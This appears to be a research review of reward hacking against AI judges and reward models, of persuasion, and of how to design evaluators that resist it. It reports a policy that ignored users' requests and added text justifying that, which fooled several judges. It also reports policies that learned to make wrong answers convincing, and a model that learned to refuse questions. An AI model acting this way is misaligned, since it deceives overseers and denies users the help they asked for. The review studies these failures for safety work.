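With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 80% of the time earns about 2.0 rewards per step. One that appears in 4% and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so the policy should exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

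In the main experiment, a policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but that pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of them. In control runs without planting, the policy exploited none within 300 steps, so a short training run may leave a serious weakness undiscovered.

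All 12 cases involved hard questions. GRPO's rescaling helps explain this. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's rescaled score is about 2.5, but if the judge accepts six, each gets about 0.5. A misleading answer that the judge accepts therefore gets a larger boost on questions where honest attempts usually fail.

A rewarded style also carries over to new questions more easily than a rewarded fact. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One grader rewarded wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no learnable pattern. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, which is the chance rate. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.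 Yue and Vance's explanation is that the form of an answer does not depend on the question. The same should apply to a confident tone or a list of references, although they did not test those.

When a judge wrongly rejects answers to one type of question, the model trained against it can also learn to refuse other questions of that type. In one experiment, the judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Llama 3.1 8B then refused to answer 98% of the other questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

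### Over-optimising a reward model

The classic experiment on training against an imperfect evaluator is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

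The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

gain in gold score = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. Larger policies gained less but did not over-optimise more.

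Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point did not improve the gold score it reached at a given distance from that point. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, even though extra length stops helping beyond a certain point. They did not expect their policies to manipulate the reward model actively, because the policies were too weak to do so.

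Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far optimisation can safely go with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the useful drift, measured as KL divergence, grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data allows only about 0.7 more units. In the style example above, moving from 1% to 60% took 2.1 units. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. However, they selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

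### More convincing wrong answers

A gold model is itself only a proxy for the truth. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) instead used school arithmetic, where a program can check the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote answers and judged them without a reference solution, and training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

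| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The last two rows come from one of three runs, and the d′ values are calculated with the formulas from the JUPE experiment. In JUPE, explanations shifted the judges' thresholds but barely changed d′. Training shifted the judge's threshold and also lowered d′, because it replaced the policy's wrong answers with ones that were harder to tell from right answers. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the new wrong answers, so a more lenient judge cannot be the whole explanation.

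The training also made the model better at fooling judges that took no part in it. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, which raised accuracy by 3 points without inflating the judge's verdicts.

The low accuracy makes the effect look larger than it would be for a better policy, because the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct cannot exceed the share that are wrong. When the policy reasoned before answering and got 84% right, the gap after training was only about 9 points.

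### Training against judges that reason

Liu and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' design to AI judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained three policies against the smaller judges with no drift penalty, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

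Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge. With judges that did not reason, the gold judge's score rose and then fell, as in the earlier work, and larger judges only delayed the fall.

In a separate test with the 14-billion-parameter judge, drift penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent the fall either. The drift formula suggests these penalties were weak. At a weight of 0.1, an advantage of one standard deviation would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000, though the formula applies only loosely because GRPO rescales scores.

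The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters only seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores for the policies trained with them kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained this way, they found that all of them used the same strategy to deceive the judges. The policy did not do what users had asked, and it added text justifying this as the correct response.

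The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy's win rate on creative writing was 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Its win rate on hard technical prompts was only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

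The gold judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to answers crafted to win high ones. The judge kept approving these outputs even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to target the strategy. Policies trained from the other two starting models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, and judges newer than GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b might resist better. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model learned through trial and error to deceive two much stronger judges, without needing the kind of capability that Gao and colleagues had associated with active manipulation.

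### What a static test predicts

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge's scores agreed with the gold judge's on a fixed set of answers. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies keep a high gold score? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
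| 8B, reasoning, no imitation of the gold judge | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement with the gold judge on the static test did not predict the results of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet training against them had opposite results. A "yes" in the last column does not guarantee good answers either, since the Llama policy earned its high scores by deception. The judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning may have copied its blind spots too, so that text that fooled them also fooled the gold judge.

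Lyu and colleagues found a similar reversal with two related judges. The more accurate judge graded 97.9% of a policy's ordinary answers correctly, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard questions. The other graded 93.3% correctly, and a policy exploited it in only one of three runs.

Static tests still have some use. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school arithmetic against a range of judges, with no drift penalty. The table shows the seven judges used to train the smaller policy. The second column gives the chance, before training, that each judge scored a right answer above a wrong one.

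| Judge | Right answer scored higher | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

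Every judge accepted more answers after training, but the policies did not become detectably more accurate. The judges' rewards may not explain the smaller policy's result, because rewarding correct answers directly did not clearly raise its accuracy either. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge's reward raised it by more than 4 points.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones beforehand were fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 combinations of policy and judge (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang's test may have predicted more than Liu and colleagues' because Wang used answers from the policies themselves, while Liu and colleagues used answers from other models and compared closely matched judges. But even Wang's best judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to accepting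 about 47%.

### Training a Sender in a persuasion game

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) trained a model specifically to persuade, whereas persuasion was a side effect of training in all the experiments above. The Sender, Llama 3.2 3B, argued for claims taken from debate websites and similar sources. The Receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, stated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Reinforcement learning rewarded the Sender for moving the Receiver towards support, while the Receiver's weights stayed fixed.

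The table shows the average movement in points, before and after training with one of two algorithms, which gave similar results.

| Receiver | One message | Three messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

With three messages, training nearly doubled the Sender's effect on the Receiver it had trained against. The Sender also became more persuasive to the two Receivers it had not trained against, so it had learned more than one model's quirks. It was still much less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, which moved the same Llama Receiver by 1.27 points over three messages without any training in the game. The drift penalty can have done little to restrain the Sender, because its weight was only 0.001. At that weight, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies an answer's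 odds by about 22,000.

The choice of Receiver mattered more than the training. Even the untrained Sender moved Mistral 7B by more than a point with a single message. By Bayes plausibility, a Receiver whose position was proportional to its belief would not move on average. The seven-point scale has thresholds a Sender could exploit, but a shift this large from a weak Sender suggests that Mistral was responding to the mere presence of an argument, much as the JUPE judges did. Cheng and You present the game as a form of Bayesian persuasion and report that the trained Sender's messages contained more information. But the reward did not depend on whether a claim was true, and most claims were matters of opinion, so the scores don't indicate whether the extra information left the Receivers better informed.

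## Whether AI judges are easier to persuade than people

A developer who distrusts an AI judge can hire people instead, but people can be misled too. Evaluators can differ in how much a single justification sways them, how well they hold up when a Sender searches for justifications that work, whether they make the same errors as each other, and whether they can check what the Sender writes. The evidence so far suggests that a single justification misleads people and models in a similar way. AI judges seem to share more errors than people do, and they are much more exposed to a long search for persuasive justifications.

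### The same advocates before people and models

The best-known direct comparison is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. In one format, one model with access to the story argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. In the other, two copies of the model debated, one for each answer. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

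| Judge | No argument | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and the model, so people's lead was no larger than before they saw any argument. A single advocate raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. However, Khan and colleagues had selected the people, training 30 recruits and keeping the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. On the same transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, while people who had read debates were underconfident.

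The accuracy figures also do not show why the model did badly with one advocate. It would score 54% if it were too trusting and believed 98% of the right advocates and 90% of the wrong ones, but also if it were close to guessing and believed 54% of the right ones and 46% of the wrong ones.

People's lead in debates had disappeared a year later, in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Sixty-eight people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after talking with one or two GPT-4o advisers. After debates, people judged correctly 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B 70.7%. With one adviser, people were right 60% of the time and Qwen about 52%. GPT-4o reached 78.5% in debates when its prompt included a participant's background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. The models may have had an advantage, since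 they could have learned about some of these claims in training.

Rahman and colleagues also report people's verdicts separately for right and wrong advisers, so the formulas from the JUPE experiment can be applied to people. In the table below, a person who sides with the adviser counts as accepting its answer.

| People's verdicts | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
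| Before hearing the adviser | 61% | 38% | −0.01 | 0.58 |
| After hearing the adviser | 37% | 16% | −0.66 | 0.67 |

The adviser made people much more willing to accept its answer but hardly better at telling whether it was right. The JUPE judges showed the same pattern. Their threshold for accepting an answer moved less, but they read only one short explanation, whereas the people had a three-round conversation.

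A larger experiment with people points the same way. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because they also followed wrong predictions more often, in some cases with an increase at least as large as for correct ones.

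Extremely persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and it made people take longer to decide. This resembles the finding that, for AI judges, rhetoric adds little to a plain explanation. The explanations always defended GPT-4o's actual prediction, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a Sender that knows its answer is wrong.

### Different cues

Even if people and models are equally easy to persuade, different texts may persuade them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where posters mark any reply that changed their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply separately. Their verdicts matched the poster's for 54% to 59% of replies, compared with 50% for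 guessing. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. These figures don't show whether either model is easier to persuade than people, because the researchers chose the replies so that exactly half had persuaded the author. Gemini's acceptance rate fell to about 20% when it had to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the author. In signal detection terms, its threshold for accepting a reply rose from −0.84 to +0.83, while its ability to pick out the replies that had persuaded the author stayed low (d′ was 0.31, then 0.23).

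Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Assertive wording helped with people but had no clear effect on the models. People also favoured replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that relevance to the question sways models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give more weight than people to signs of credibility and less to emotion, but the evidence on emotion is thin because only about 60 replies relied on emotion alone. The experiment did not measure whether replies were correct, so a post's author who changed their mind may have been wrong to do so.

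Models and people can rank sources in opposite orders. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) reused an experiment in which people rated the credibility of obscure New Age statements on a seven-point scale. People in Guan's sample gave an average rating of 4.34 when the statement came from a scientist and 3.69 when it came from a spiritual leader. Guan tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two conditions: as themselves and in the role of particular participants. Of the twelve resulting comparisons, ten favored the spiritual leader and two were ties.

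Guan then wrote similar statements in the vocabulary of physics. The scientist was now rated higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. The models seem to give higher ratings when the vocabulary matches the speaker's role. The physics statements have no human ratings, and each version had only two statements. All the statements were meaningless by design, so the experiment measures credibility, not correctness, and neither ranking of the sources is correct.

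Guan found a similar difference between people and models in what counts as an adequate answer. When a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a religious belief "a mystery", people's confidence in the belief fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. When models played the same people, the change in confidence ranged from −0.25 to +0.09 points. For scientific beliefs, confidence fell by about a point or more in both people and models.

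### Which models give in

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, compared how easily different models are persuaded. When a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, a second model argued for a particular wrong answer. Weaker models switched to the wrong answer more often, while the persuading model's strength mattered less. Models that reasoned before answering were generally harder to persuade. Reasoning lowered the rate of switching by 3.4 points when they saw only the persuader's argument, and by 10.4 points when they also saw the persuader's reasoning.

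Seeing the persuader's reasoning made models about 21 points more likely to give in. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text. The first three replacements in the table were as long as the original.

| Text sent with the argument | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
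| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Padding worked nearly as well as real reasoning, and repetition worked better. JUPE's empty explanations did not win approval, but they came without a real argument, whereas Zhao and colleagues added padding to one. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, so a preference for certain positions could have affected the rates. They did not test people. The r/ChangeMyView results show that length helps persuade people too, but few people would find random tokens convincing.

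### A long search for what works

If each attempt to defend a wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of fooling a judge, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 56% of the time, and at least one of 100 more than 99% of the time. This holds whether the judge is a person or a model. But a frozen model will usually give the same verdict when it sees the successful text again, so the Sender can keep using that text. A person may find out about the mistake or hand over to another rater.

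People are also too slow for a search of this kind. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 11 minutes on a task. At that rate, one person would need about 110 years of full-time work to judge the 1.2 million answers in Liu and colleagues' longest training run. A Sender can still search for people's weaknesses indirectly, by training against a reward model that has learned from people's choices.

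Khan and colleagues generated several versions of each argument, had another model select the most persuasive one, and presented it to an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo. With a single advocate, choosing from more versions made advocates for wrong answers more persuasive relative to advocates for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, choosing from more versions raised the judge's accuracy, because the debater with the right answer gained more persuasiveness. They did not vary the number of versions for human judges, so the experiment does not show whether people would also have become less accurate.

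### Whether evaluators repeat each other's errors

Suppose nine raters judge an answer, each is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least five raters are wrong. The probability of this is the sum of C(9, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9, or about 10%, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine. If the nine raters are instead copies of one judge that always give the same verdict, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

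Panels of different models fall between these cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, which is higher than the 90% in the example mainly because wrong votes could split between two labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

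Kohli summarises this as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 9 and ρ = 0.39, this gives 2.2.

Human errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human ratings are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. If every rater is wrong with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the probability that a second rater is also wrong on an item the first got wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). The table uses p = 0.3 throughout.

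| Raters | Error correlation (ρ) | Chance that a second rater is also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 30% |
| People | 0.08–0.16 | 36–42% |
| Different models | 0.33–0.39 | 53–57% |
| Copies of one model | 1 | 100% |

However, the comparison favours people. The "right" label for each item was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose, so a mistake that most people make would count as right. People's errors could therefore be more correlated than Kohli estimates.

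Better models can make more correlated errors. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each answered 91% to 93% of one set of preference questions correctly. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five weaker open-weight models. When one of the three was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. As a panel, the three were still far more accurate than the five weaker models (93% versus 71%) because they were individually wrong much less often.

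People and models also make some of the same errors. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people agreed with the default AI judge on 68% of claims after debates. They would have agreed on 58% if their errors had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.24 between their errors.

Asking the same judge several times removes only the errors that vary between runs. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on a debate was 4 points more accurate than taking a single verdict. When the judge heard only one advocate, majority voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

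All these correlations come from answers that nobody had selected to fool a particular judge. A Sender that looks for weaknesses several judges share would cause more overlap. Liu and colleagues' policy fooled a judge it had never trained against.

### Who can check, and who does

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. In an earlier study, people who had the text were right 89% of the time on a similar but probably somewhat harder set of questions. The model could evidently answer the questions about as well as people when it could read the story, so its poor results with a single advocate came from having to rely on the advocate.

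The judges who couldn't read the story could only partly check what the advocates told them, using a program that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. AI judges were less accurate when advocates could argue but not quote. They were most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments, because any free text helped the side with the wrong answer. They also sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

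People often choose not to check an AI system's answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants difficult trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants could rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on emphatically worded answers 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

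Relying on an emphatic answer is a mistake only when the answer is wrong. GPT-4o's emphatic answers to a separate set of exam questions were wrong 11% to 18% of the time, depending on the language. Rathi and colleagues multiply this error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often someone would rely on a wrong emphatic answer. For GPT-4o, the result is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was wrong much more often, it is 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people would rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable when they see only the opening words.

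GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this did not protect Japanese speakers, because they were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so the OpenAssistant reward model's similar preference for plain phrases may come partly from the people who rated its training data.

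### A fair test

None of these experiments measures the threshold and discriminability of both people and current models on the same justifications. The design of *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) comes close. Nineteen undergraduates and three language models rated answers to the same 40 competition-level mathematics questions, sometimes with a justification and sometimes without. But each student rated only 8 answers with a justification and 8 without, for a total of 152 student ratings per condition. Even with right and wrong answers pooled, a change of less than about 11 percentage points in the students' acceptance rate would not be statistically significant.

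A fair test would need answers that a program or a reliable reference can mark as right or wrong, so that a mistake most people make does not count as correct. People and AI judges would see the same answers with the same justifications and have the same access to sources. Both groups would also judge each answer without a justification, but no rater would see both versions. The researchers would report how often each group rejected right and wrong answers, and calculate c and d′ from those rates. They would also need to test each model with several prompts, because the change from author to observer moved Gemini's threshold further than any explanation moved the average JUPE judge's.

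The test would have to be much larger than the one with the undergraduates. Suppose justifications make one group's rejection rate for wrong answers fall by 10 percentage points more than the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need each group to make about 750 judgements of wrong answers with justifications and 750 of wrong answers without them. They would need more if raters tended to make the same errors.

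To include the effect of a search, the researchers could let a Sender try the same number of justifications on a person and on a model, keep the most successful ones from each, and show both sets to new people and other models. This would measure how much more easily a search succeeds against a model than against a person, and how often a justification that fooled one evaluator also fools others.

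## Designing an evaluator that resists persuasion

A policy adapts to its evaluator during training, so the evaluator's rule has to work on the justifications the policy will write in response, which may look nothing like those in past data. Two economics papers by Glazer and Rubinstein solve a small version of this design problem. In both, the Sender wants approval whatever the facts are, and the Receiver commits to a rule that the Sender knows. The Receiver chooses one fact to check in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), while the Sender chooses which fact to show in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006).

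### A bar that allows for the Sender's choice

Suppose an answer is scored on two qualities, such as how well a program handles ordinary inputs and how well it handles unusual ones. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the two are independent. The Receiver should approve the answer when the scores add up to at least 1. The Sender knows both scores but can prove only one.

The two qualities of a justified request average at least 1/2. If chance decided which quality the Receiver saw, the best bar for approval would be 1/2, and the Receiver would err in 1/4 of cases. But the Sender shows whichever quality is higher. With the same bar, the Receiver still errs in 1/4 of cases, but every error is a false approval, so half of all unjustified requests succeed.

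For a bar t of at least 1/2, the error rate is

(1 − t)² + ½(2t − 1)².

The first term is the share of false approvals and the second is the share of justified requests that the Receiver turns down.

| Bar | False approvals | Wrongful rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 2/3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| 3/4 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% |

The best bar is 2/3, which gives errors in 1/6 of cases. Bayes' rule leads to the same bar. If the higher quality is v, the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to v, so the request is justified with probability 2 − 1/v, which reaches 1/2 at v = 2/3. The Receiver therefore has no reason to abandon its rule once it has seen the evidence. The 2004 paper proves that an optimal rule always has this property.

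No other rule does better. An answer with qualities (0.6, 0.6) deserves approval, while answers with (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) do not. Any one quality shown for the good answer could also be shown for one of the bad ones. The Receiver must therefore reject the good answer or accept a bad one, and its error probabilities for the three add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. They divide all possible answers into such triples and find that the overall error rate cannot be below 1/6.

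The Receiver can also limit which evidence counts. Suppose it should accept programs that pass at least three of five tests and reject the rest. Each test is equally likely to be passed or failed, and the Sender can show only two passes. If the Receiver accepts any two passes, it errs in 10 of the 32 possible cases. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, it accepts two passes only if they are on neighbouring tests, such as the second and third, and errs in 5 cases. It errs in only 4 if it splits the tests into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts two passes only from the same group. Any three passes include such a pair, so the Receiver errs only when a program passes exactly two tests and both are in the same group.

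An evaluator trained on unselected evidence would learn the threshold of 1/2 and keep using it after the Sender began selecting evidence. The calculation also assumes that the Sender cannot fake the evidence it shows, which is true of a test log that the evaluator can confirm but not of most text in a justification.

### Hiding the justification or raising the threshold

An evaluator that never sees a justification cannot be swayed by it. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, judges were stricter without an explanation but had about the same discriminability, so hiding the explanation lost little information. Hiding it would have lost more in Khan and colleagues' reading test, where a single advocate raised people's accuracy by 18 points.

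The reasoning can't be hidden from the evaluator when it is the output being judged, as in a proof or a research report. A policy can also put the persuasive text in the answer itself, as the deceptive Llama policy did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

An evaluator with a higher acceptance threshold still reads the justification but needs more apparent support to accept an answer. How much this helps depends on how well the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones (its discriminability, d′). With plain justifications, the average judge in Cai and colleagues' experiment had a d′ of 0.61. If 30% of answers were correct, its best threshold would be about +1.4, where it would reject 96% of wrong answers and 86% of right ones. It would then give 71 correct verdicts in 100, one more than if it rejected every answer unread. A judge with a d′ of 2 would give 86 correct verdicts in 100 at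 its own best threshold.

Instructions have only partly protected judges from persuasion. The best instruction that Cai and colleagues tried recovered 6 of the nearly 16 points lost, and Hwang and colleagues found that prompts removed only part of the effect of persuasive remarks.

A higher threshold may have no effect during training. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so taking a point off every answer leaves the update unchanged. With pass-or-fail rewards, a higher threshold does have an effect, but it makes passes rarer. A misleading answer that still passes is more likely to be the only one in its group that does, and GRPO reinforces it more strongly as a result.

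### Checking some of the claims

An evaluator with tools can run code, look up a reference or search a record, but it seldom has time to check everything. In the model by Glazer and Rubinstein, the Receiver can sometimes get more from a limited number of checks by choosing them at random after the Sender has made its claims. But in the case with two qualities, a Receiver that checks one at random errs in 1/4 of cases, compared with 1/6 for the fixed bar of 2/3.

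Suppose a program should pass at least two of three tests, all eight combinations of results are equally likely, and the Receiver can run only one test. Under any fixed rule, the Receiver errs in at least 2 of the 8 cases. It does better by asking the Sender to name two tests that the program passes, then running one of them at random. A program that passes two or three tests is always accepted. Each of the three cases with a single pass is wrongly accepted half the time, so the expected number of errors falls to 1.5. The choice has to be random because a Sender who could predict which test the Receiver would run could safely lie about the other.

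A judge needs to check more than a few of the claims in a long justification. Suppose that every wrong answer contains one false claim among ten and correct answers contain none. A judge that checks three claims at random, without mistakes, catches 30% of the wrong answers. As calculated earlier for references, when 30% of answers are correct, the judge must catch at least 57% of the wrong ones for a passed check to justify approval, so it must check at least six of the ten claims.

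Naboulsi's reference checker caught 78% of fabricated citations but also flagged some real ones. Each check takes time, and some claims have no tool that can test them. Tools can also mislead, as when Shah and colleagues' judges treated a missing entry in a record as proof that a document was current.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long or confident text can try to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues' projection method almost eliminated the average accuracy loss from hedging in fixed comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines what happens when a policy trains against the corrected model.

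A correction for a bias in the evaluator can fail when the answers produced in training differ from those used to fit it. Developers measure the bias on a test set, fit the correction there, and confirm on similar data that the bias is gone. Training then moves the policy towards answers that may be unlike the test set, and in those answers the feature they corrected for may be linked to other features that still earn reward.

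Suppose, as a simplified example, that a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and that the developer wants only accuracy. The correction removes length from the score. In the paper's model, with a drift penalty of β = 1, training shifts each feature by the sum of its correlations with the features that earn reward, counting its correlation with itself as 1. The correlations are measured across the starting policy's answers. The table uses correlations of magnitude 0.5 and shows how far training shifts confidence and accuracy before and after the correction.

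| Longer answers from the starting policy are | Shift in confidence | Shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident and more accurate | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 |
| Equally confident and less accurate | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |

In the first row, the reward for length had restrained confidence and promoted accuracy, so removing it does harm. In the second row, the same correction helps. If length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in the test set, every test on it gives the same result for both policies. The paper proves that no score computed from the test set alone can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. The developer can distinguish the two by measuring quality and the other features on the policies trained before and after the correction.

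The main experiment used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model. Each run subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, and there were four runs at each setting.

| | Average length, in tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | Trivia accuracy | Average stated confidence | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
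| No penalty | 204 | 61% | 56% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4 points | 188 | 61% | 52% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 8 points | 170 | 62% | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |

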